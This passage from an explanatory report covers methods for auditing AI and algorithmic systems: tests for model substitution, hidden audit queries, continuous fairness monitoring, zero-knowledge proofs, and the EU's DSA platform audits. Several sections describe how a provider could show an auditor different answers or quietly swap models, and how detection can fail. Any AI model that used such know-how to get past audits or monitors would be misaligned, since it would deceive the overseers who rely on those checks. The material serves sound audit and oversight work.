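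The system gave the expected answer in all 47 test cases, 19 of which were attempts to get around the rules with missing, malformed or duplicate information. To test whether training under such controls produces a useful model, Zhang and colleagues simulated it with 54,446 blood samples from 25 donation centres, training a model to detect iron deficiency from a routine blood count. The average AUROC was 0.872, the same as for a model trained on the pooled data and higher than the 0.845 that centres achieved by training alone. Of the 25 centres, 24 benefited.

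The five institutions were still waiting for approvals and had not yet trained a model together on live data, so the installation tested the controls and the learning was tested only in simulation. FLA³ does not examine the updates, so an approved hospital could still send a harmful one. Signing each log record separately exposes alterations but not necessarily the deletion of a whole record, so an auditor should ask for numbered entries and a copy of the log held by someone other than the operator.

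### Stopping an update at a legal border

The law sometimes lets a site use its data domestically but not contribute them to a model that other countries receive. If all sites share one model, the site must leave such data out of training, so its own model cannot benefit from them either. Withanage and colleagues designed Federated Forensics for police forces in this position.

The system has three layers: local agencies, a regional hub and a national or international coordinator. Each agency trains separately on restricted and unrestricted material and labels each update by the kind of material used. The hub uses both kinds of update for the regional model but forwards only the unrestricted ones to the coordinator. When the hub receives the wider model, it blends it with what the regional model learned from the restricted material.

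In the test, four simulated agencies in two regions learned to recognise eight families of malware. Two families were restricted to the first region. The hub blocked all 50 restricted updates over five runs and let all 100 others through. The first region's agencies identified the restricted families with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 0% when they left the material out and about 97.4% when they ignored the restriction. The second region's agencies could not recognise these families at all, as intended.

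The 0% was inevitable, since a model cannot name a family that was absent from its training. The system did less well against a more demanding comparison, in which each agency trained alone. Both agencies with restricted material recognised it slightly better when they trained alone. On its full caseload, one did about as well alone and the other did better alone. The test therefore shows that the hub can enforce a border, but not that these agencies gained from working together. The test also ran on one machine, and all the agencies behaved honestly.

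The labels are the weakest point for an auditor. The hub logs every update it includes or blocks, but it cannot detect when an agency has labelled restricted material as unrestricted, so an auditor would have to compare a sample of labels with the case files. The auditor has to go to the region for these records, because the hub does not report what it withheld to the national coordinator, in case this reveals a sensitive operation.

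### Training one large model across distant data centres

Developers of large models spread training over several sites to get enough computing power and electricity. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the data. Normally, the sites combine their results after every batch, which requires very fast connections.

A single company can lay its own cables between its training sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and that NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. It also describes a hypothetical run at 23 American sites linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would compute for about five seconds per batch and need less than a quarter of a second to combine their results. The network would cost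 about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Exchanging results after every batch is impractical over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, the exchanges for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years. Sites can instead exchange results less often, much as in federated learning. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site takes up to 500 training steps on its own before the sites average their changes. That alone would cut the 5,000 years to ten, and developers can reduce the traffic further by compressing the updates. INTELLECT-1, the model trained on three continents, used both techniques. Its sites worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes synchronising.

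Training a model at several sites lowers its quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computing power by a third.

By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. The computation used had been growing about twentyfold a year for internet training and about fivefold for the largest training runs. If both trends continued through 2026, the largest models overall would now use about 250 times as much computation as those trained over the internet. Epoch AI still doubted that internet projects would catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough computing power.

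### Who holds the records, and which authority is competent

Whether somebody coordinates the training matters more to an auditor than how far apart the machines are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training at distant sites under a central coordinator, and "decentralised" for training without a central coordinator on computers that a community contributes. Epoch AI calls both kinds decentralised, so a regulator reading about a "decentralised" project should check whether it has a central coordinator.

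If one company coordinates the training, it can keep a complete record of which sites took part, what data each received and how the model changed. The competent authority should therefore ideally be one with power over that company, although it may need help from abroad to confirm what happened at a foreign site.

Federated training divides the evidence between authorities. If the lender's head office runs the server, the regulator there can demand the saved updates and repeat the averaging, but only the regulator in a branch's own country may be able to inspect the loan files. The two regulators have to cooperate to trace a fault from the model back to the data, and they need the same identifiers for rounds and versions. In the police example, Withanage and colleagues favour the regional hub because it has legal authority over the restriction and can record every decision in one place.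 A local agency has the authority but cannot prove to others that it complied, while an international server could keep the record but may lack the authority to decide.

Without a coordinator, there may be no complete record. In the networks that some start-ups hope to build, participants would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, pass the model directly to one another and replace any machine that failed. A national authority could question the participants in its own country, but nobody could answer for the whole run or stop it. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in such networks, including less concentration of power and access to private data that stay with their owners.

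As of July 2025, no training system was fully decentralised. Prime Intellect, for example, organised the training of INTELLECT-1, so a regulator could ask it for the list of contributors and the saved versions of the model. If a network ever trains a model without a coordinating company, regulators can still approach the firms that use it. A lender that adopted such a model would remain answerable for its loan decisions, even if it could not identify whose data had shaped the model. Its regulator could then require more extensive testing or a model with a documented history.

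## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

The lender's regulator can measure a parity gap precisely and still know little about the model that will decide on next month's applications. A system may answer an auditor differently from its ordinary users, run in a different version in another region, or change once the audit is over. This can happen without any intent to mislead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 worsened the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice, and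 a Reuters report that Meta's advertisement library gave Japanese regulators too favourable a picture of scam advertising.

The basic check for a loan model is to send the same applications through the audit interface and the ordinary service, and compare the decisions. If 300 randomly chosen applications all receive matching decisions, the disagreement rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The auditor should send both copies on the same day, because a monthly update in between could also cause mismatches. The same comparison works between two branches that are supposed to use the same version.

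Language models need a statistical test, because they can answer the same question differently each time.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers to the same prompts. One batch comes from the service under test. The other comes from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the auditor runs, or the same service at an earlier date. The test compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matches:

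distance = average match within batch 1 + average match within batch 2 − 2 × average match between the batches

If the same model wrote both batches, answers match about as often between the batches as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose each answer is "yes" or "no", and one model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the other 50%. Two answers from the first model match 68% of the time, two from the second 50%, and one from each 50%. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain such a distance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the batches and recalculate the distance each time.

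The test had a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. It was looking for watermarking, which marks a text so that software can recognise it later, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Replacement of the whole model was easier to detect, and the test caught every case except some between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

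In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 services at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine companies and passed on all its services. According to the paper, he did the work at Stanford and no provider saw it before publication. A failed test does not mean that a service is worse. On a programming task, the measured distance between a service's answers and those of the published weights explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

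### Telling a substitute from an honest difference in settings

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider secretly serving a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider may do this to save money or because its servers are busy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 more answers with a local copy of the advertised model, scores them all and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks across prompts is suspicious.

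Honest providers can fail such tests, because they run the same model with different settings. They may make its word choices more or less random, penalise repetition or add instructions of their own. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these settings from substitution. They score each answer by how much its words would surprise the advertised model:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

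The test first adjusts the model's assumed randomness until the batch's scores balance out at about zero, which removes most differences that affect all answers alike. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, as answers written by another model tend to do. It raises an alarm when the count exceeds what 16 to 19 honest configurations would normally produce, which was between five and eight answers out of 200.

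On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They also simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute had answered one in ten. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, the test detected the substitution in at least 69% of these audits, and an audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. When the answers were long, the test almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform. The detection rate was at most 7% even when that substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

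After the researchers calibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same honest settings, neither test detected any of the one-in-ten substitutions in the main comparison. The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm, and adapted the older tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The result also depends on the list of honest settings. When the researchers left repetition penalties off the list, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9%. One provider openly adds instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to question the provider, but it does not prove substitution. The method requires the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders do not have for models such as Claude or Gemini.

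When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can compare a reseller's service with the official one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did this for unofficial resellers, which researchers often use in countries without official access. They identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers one model) at only three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that compares a model's characteristic answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that an endpoint that passes once may later serve a different model.

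### Watching one service for changes

An auditor has to test often to notice a change soon after it happens, so each test has to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. Each check requested a single word fragment and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. The paper puts the cost at $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only some services disclose these probabilities.

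Chauvin and colleagues found a way to detect changes to a language model from its answers alone. With its randomness set to zero, a model should always choose the most probable word. For some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny computing differences decide between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie. The auditor finds five such prompts and collects 50 answers to each, then asks for three more answers per prompt at every later check. If a model that used to give either of two words now gives only one of them, it has probably changed. An unchanged model would give the same word three times for any one prompt in a quarter of checks, but for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

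On a set of deliberately altered models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only the models' answers reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. Together AI's public list of changes confirms one of the eight, where the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

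This sensitivity is a drawback for regulators because the method often detected a single additional step of training, which may make no practical difference to users. An auditor can use the method to decide when to measure again, but still has to check whether the parity gap or any other audited property has changed.

### Hiding which queries count

An auditor can also include check queries, whose correct answers are already known, for instance because someone has sent the same applications through the ordinary service. If the firm alters some of its answers for the audit, the probability that at least one check query reveals this is:

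P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the firm cannot tell a check query from any other. Each check query exposes an altered answer with probability qm/n, so the bracket raised to the power k is the probability that no check query exposes one.

With 400 queries, 50 check queries and q = 1, the auditor detects 40 altered answers more than 99% of the time, but two altered answers only 22% of the time. But in an audit with 200 people per group, two altered answers can change the parity gap by a full percentage point, because each shifts its group's approval rate by half a point.

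In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a protocol called R²esPIR, which hides the audited queries among many others. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the firm agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as all 50,000 of a branch's applicants in one year.
2. The firm runs its model on every case and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that fixes the contents of the table without revealing them.
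3. The auditor draws a random sample of the cases, including the check queries, and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it has chosen.
4. The auditor confirms that the answers come from the table the firm committed to, compares the check queries with their known answers, and calculates the parity gap.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, with a 1 in the third position, and encrypts each number. The firm multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds the results, which gives an encrypted version of 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The firm cannot read any of the encrypted numbers, and only the auditor can decrypt the total.

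A firm that does not know which answers will be audited has to consider the whole table. Suppose the lender's true parity gap in one country is ten points, the regulator tolerates five, and the audit covers 9,604 of the 50,000 applicants. If the lender knows which cases are audited, it must alter at least 241 answers, or 2.5% of the audit, to hide the excess. If it does not know, it would have to alter about 2,319 answers, or 4.6% of the table, to be 95% sure of passing, according to the paper's formula. With 50 check queries and q = 1, this raises the chance of detection from 72% to 91%.

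The second figure is less certain than the first. The theorem shows how many alterations are enough to pass reliably, but it does not prove that a firm making fewer would fail. The calculated detection rates therefore apply to a firm that wants to be fairly sure of passing.

Godinot's team calculated the chances of detection for models trained on three datasets. They assumed a firm wants to hide half its parity gap and pass with 80% probability. The table shows some of the results with 50 check queries and q = 0.8.

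| Data and groups compared | True parity gap | Smaller group's share of cases | Detection, known queries | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 34% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 19% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit card clients, marital status | 0.9 points | 46% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
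| Hate speech posts, language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries often about doubled the chance of detection, but this helps little when the chance is already small. For the hate speech data, where the gap and the smaller group are both small, even 50 check queries would almost always miss the alterations.

The extra computing is modest. Retrieving one answer took about 1 millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from a table of eight gibibytes. At the faster rate, an auditor could retrieve 9,604 answers in about ten seconds. These times exclude preparing the table, which includes running the model on every candidate. That step takes little computing for a loan model but could take a lot for a large language model.

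The firm knows the candidate set, so the protocol cannot prevent every kind of manipulation. The auditor also learns little from the result about people whom the set does not represent. Godinot's team consider letting the auditor send encrypted queries directly to the model, which would make a shared candidate set unnecessary, but conclude that this usually requires changes to the model and too much computing.

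### Updates that preserve an audited result

A lender that updates its models every month will soon be using models that nobody has audited. Repeating the audit for all 240 versions a year would take about 2.3 million queries. Ajarra and Basu propose that a firm declare in advance which class of models it may switch to. In what they call a weak audit, the auditor finds one model in that class with nearly the same parity gap as the audited model, and in a strong audit, the auditor finds all such models. After a strong audit, if the audited gap is three points and the permitted difference is half a point, the lender could adopt any declared model with a gap between 2.5 and 3.5 points.

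The number of cases an auditor needs depends on how many different patterns of treatment between groups the class can produce. With three applicants, two from group A and one from group B, there are eight possible combinations of decisions but only five possible parity gaps. For example, approving everyone and refusing everyone both give a gap of zero. Ajarra and Basu base a measure of complexity, the SP dimension, on this kind of count. They prove that the number of cases needed for a weak audit grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. If the class has unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough.

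Their guarantees can require a great deal of data. For a finite class of |F| models and a permitted failure probability of δ, a weak audit takes on the order of 18/ε² × ln(8|F|/δ) cases. With 1,000 models, an ε of two percentage points and a δ of 5%, that is about 540,000 cases, more than ten times a branch's annual applicants. In the experiments, the firm could replace its original model, a logistic regression, with a neural network or a random forest. The researchers needed only 1,000 cases to estimate what share of a sample of possible replacements would keep the same gap, and were off by at most half a percentage point.

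An update that preserves the parity gap between men and women may still harm a smaller group, such as older women. A regulator who wants to approve updates in advance has to specify every property that must stay the same and check whether the applicant population has changed.

### Continuous monitoring without extra false alarms

Instead of approving updates in advance, a regulator could monitor the lender's decisions as they arrive. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fair lender's latest decisions once a month at the 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines this problem in AI systems that judge other AI systems' answers. When researchers repeated a standard test after every observation, it raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the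 unchanged data streams in two datasets. A test designed for continuous use did so in 3%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain such a test as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the lender treats two groups differently. At each step, the auditor looks at the decisions for one applicant from each group and updates the gambler's wealth:

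new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (a − b))

Here a is 1 if the lender approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and b is defined the same way for the applicant from group B. The gambler has to set the stake λ before knowing the decisions. With λ = 0.1, the gambler gains 10% when the lender approves only the applicant from group A, and loses 10% when it approves only the one from group B.

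If the two approval rates are equal, the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's actual wealth ever reaches $1/α is then at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20. This limit holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often the auditor checks.

Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B. With λ = 0.1, the gambler wins on 27.5% of pairs and loses on 22.5%, and typical wealth reaches $20 after about 1,200 pairs. A branch with 25,000 applicants a year from each group would process that many in about two and a half weeks. Reaching $20 takes longer in practice, because the auditor doesn't know the best stake and has to adjust it as decisions arrive. Halving the gap in approval rates slightly more than quadruples the wait.

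The auditor can also allow for a gap by splitting the initial dollar between two bets, one on each direction, and subtracting the tolerated gap from the winnings at every step.

The test still works if the model or the applicants change, provided that the gap lasts once it appears. It may miss a gap that later closes. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected this sooner than repeated standard tests corrected for the repetition, and kept false alarms within the limit. Uncorrected standard tests were sometimes faster, but had a very high rate of false alarms.

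Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied related methods to models that predict which American borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so a model may underestimate the number of early repayments even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu therefore tested predictions of how many loans would be repaid early separately from predictions of which ones. On data from 2016 to 2025, the test of how many raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a regularly retrained model and one unchanged since 2015. The main test of which ones, which had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, never raised an alarm. A bank could respond by adjusting the predicted level of early repayment instead of replacing the model.

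Another of Xu's tests detected a weakening in the unchanged model's predictions in April 2018. This test's guarantee is less strict, because it is only that the average time before a false alarm is at least 20 months. A regulator should therefore ask which kind of guarantee a monitoring system offers.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that detectors of this kind raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold the researchers tried. It recommends testing the software on data without a known problem and publishing the number of alarms. The alarms also caused harm in that study because the system responded to them automatically. A lender's regulator would do better to treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate.

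### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can show that a particular model produced a decision without revealing the model:

1. **Commit.** The lender publishes a digest of the model's weights. It cannot feasibly find other weights with the same digest.
2. **Compute.** The lender runs the model on an application.
3. **Prove.** The lender's computer creates a proof that the model behind the digest gives this decision for this application.
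4. **Verify.** The regulator checks the proof against the digest.

The third step takes the most work, because the proof has to cover every calculation in the model. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 work in which proving one prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. At that speed, one machine would need about nine months to prove 9,604 predictions. The technique has since improved considerably, and in 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in less than 15 minutes.

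That is still too slow for a chatbot to prove every answer while the user waits. But a regulator could pick past answers at random and ask for proofs of those. Checking a proof is much quicker than creating one, as the PoCoFL experiments on federated learning showed.

An auditor who has a copy of the approved model can often check the service with fewer resources by rerunning a sample of requests on that copy. Language models normally give varying answers because they choose words partly at random, but the provider can record the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Chauvin and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Token-DiFR, that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy using the same seed. Small differences between computers can still change some words, so the auditor has to allow for a few mismatches.

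### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor calculates a digest of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the software also checks the digest of the model's weights, a regulator can confirm remotely that a server is running the audited version.

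This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor performs the calculation only once, in the ordinary way. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown for language models on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that it was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

But the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who found a flaw in the chip might be able to forge its signature. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on the hardware. Godinot and colleagues also point out that having to install particular machines limits where regulators can use the hardware approach. The lender would need suitable processors in all 20 countries, or would have to send every application to a place that has them.

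### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes only the specific statement proved. Suppose the lender proves that its committed model has a parity gap of less than two points on a set of applications. If the lender chose that set, it may not resemble any real population. As in other audits, the regulator therefore has to draw the sample, and the lender should commit to the model before seeing the sample.

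A proof can also establish the wrong property. For example, a proof that the lender trained its model by an agreed method does not show that the method produces fair results. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2023 system that proves a firm trained a decision tree fairly, and a 2025 system that proves fairness on the data a model receives in use. The second is closer to what the lender's regulator wants to know.

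Finally, the lender has to use the committed model for its customers. It could print the model's digest and a reference number on every decision letter. The regulator could then select letters at random, ask for a proof that the model with that digest made each decision, and check that the application in the proof matches what the applicant submitted.

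## What legally required audits have found

Some firms already have to let outsiders check their algorithmic systems. The EU requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, and New York City requires them for some hiring software. Under a settlement with the US government, Meta had to let an outside firm check who saw housing advertisements on its platforms.

### The Digital Services Act's yearly audits

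The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Each company chooses its own auditor, but must give the auditor access to all relevant data and publish the report.

Under the Commission's audit rules, which Eurlexa reproduces, the auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty. "Positive" means the auditor has concluded with reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor remarks on the platform's own benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion. "Negative" means the platform did not comply. If an opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

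Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping documents for a fixed period. The most important ones, in Articles 34 and 35, are much vaguer. Platforms have to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, for instance to minors, public health or elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The law sets no numerical limit for any of these risks.

The first auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. It takes five ways of gathering evidence from financial auditing, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, explain. At the lender, an auditor could use them as follows:

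- **Inspection:** read the policy for approving model updates, or a sample of the code.
- **Observation:** watch staff approve an update.
- **Inquiry:** ask managers how they handle complaints.
- **Confirmation:** ask the credit-history company which data it supplied.
- **Re-performance:** repeat one of the lender's own checks and compare the results.

A lender could do well on all five and still refuse every older woman, unless one of its own checks happened to cover that group.

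### How auditors judged the same duties

Solarova's team compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the platforms published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers looked at three duties that depend on how an algorithm behaves.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
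|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings, and concluded that the settings had an influence | EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | KPMG could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | EY wrote that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or figures | EY accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so it left age checks unexamined |
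| Target no advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or religion | EY noted that advertisers cannot select such data | EY noted that contracts make the advertiser's side responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

A platform could pass a check that a button exists but fail a check that the button changes the feed. EY used nearly identical wording for Facebook and Instagram, although their users and feeds differ. None of the three methods for sensitive data can detect a system that infers a user's illness from the videos they watch.

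Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received its worst audit opinions where its auditor admitted to lacking evidence, while other platforms received positive opinions on similar duties even though their audit reports contained little evidence. If this pattern continues, platforms will have good reason to prefer less candid auditors.

The study covers about 180 pages from four reports. The researchers could read only the public versions, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also favour a method of their own, audits with simulated accounts, though they accept that it cannot replace checks of a platform's security or management. Some of them later used simulated accounts to test TikTok's advertising to minors, so the method is practical for at least one of the three duties.

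What a platform says about itself can also mislead auditors. Solarova's team cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For accounts that had never written a comment, 34% of videos came with the explanation that the user had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that every video had an explanation would have missed these false ones.

### Audit criteria written by the platform

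An auditor needs to know what counts as compliance. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined most of the 19 first-round reports and found that auditors were reluctant to define it. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criterion and sometimes added management's own definition. EY's contract with Meta stated that the firm would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

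The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the affected country for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient. The audit at least made the definition public, so regulators and users can now dispute it.

Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not use profiling. NGOs had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice of this feed. EY's audit reports did not mention the problem, perhaps because EY had never worked out whether the law requires platforms to save that choice.

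The auditors ran few tests and described them vaguely. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and found that the confirmation had arrived. If this was one submission, as the wording suggests, the result is very weak evidence, because a system that failed 95% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing.

EY's report on YouTube also states that it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel reads this as a refusal to audit the part of the service that matters most. The audit rules call for auditors to analyse algorithmic systems, but require tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. He argues that the published research and whistleblowers' accounts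 should have raised such doubts.

### Duties without an opinion, and X's change of auditor

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most disputed duties. EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the European Commission was investigating them. KPMG left out six for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen.

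The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, had recommended this approach. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the firms also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, though the firms' concern is understandable. Auditors routinely reach conclusions without knowing what evidence others may hold, and they could have done so here while stating that limitation.

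FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, assessed even the duties covered by the proceedings that the Commission had opened against X in December 2023. It gave negative opinions on two of the provisions about systemic risk. No other platform received a negative opinion on those duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it.

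FTI also criticised X's assessment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider the risk of leaving the posts up.

X declined to carry out these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law requires. For the second round of audits, published in late November 2025, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

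Only two of the 19 platforms changed auditors between the rounds. One was X, and its change meant that opinions that had been negative were now missing. The audit rules allow any platform to do the same. X's motive is unknown, and a change of auditor is not in itself suspicious. Other EU rules require periodic changes so that firms and their auditors do not become too close.

This makes the overall results of the second round hard to interpret. KPMG (2026) calculates that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, while positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative ones from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself. The three shares total 100% in both years, so they evidently exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. When a platform replaces an auditor who finds a violation with one who gives no opinion,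 the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform's practices have not changed.

### What regulators and researchers can demand

Without waiting for an audit, the Commission can use the DSA to order a platform to hand over data, explain how its algorithms work and admit inspectors. Article 40 also lets outside researchers request publicly visible data directly from a platform, or internal data through a national regulator. That regulator is often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect on 29 October 2025.

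The Commission has begun to enforce the rule that gives researchers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking several transparency rules, including this one. These cases were easier than cases about systemic risk, because a regulator can establish fairly directly whether a researcher received the data.

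### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm users when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes that TikTok neither adequately assessed this "rabbit hole" effect nor did enough to reduce it. KPMG had given no opinion on the duties at issue in 2024.

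The investigators had TikTok's internal documents and data. They also analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm.

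According to the Commission, TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective because refreshing it helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. These problems appear only over time, so checking that the button exists could not have revealed them.

TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 acknowledged that repeated exposure can harm users. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition applies to videos that break no rule, so the removals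 don't show whether that safeguard works. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

An auditor would also need to know which users the safeguard covers. Martin cites an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that a control group of about 10% of users had not received design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. A test with a few accounts could easily have missed that group, which is a reason to include ongoing experiments in the inventory.

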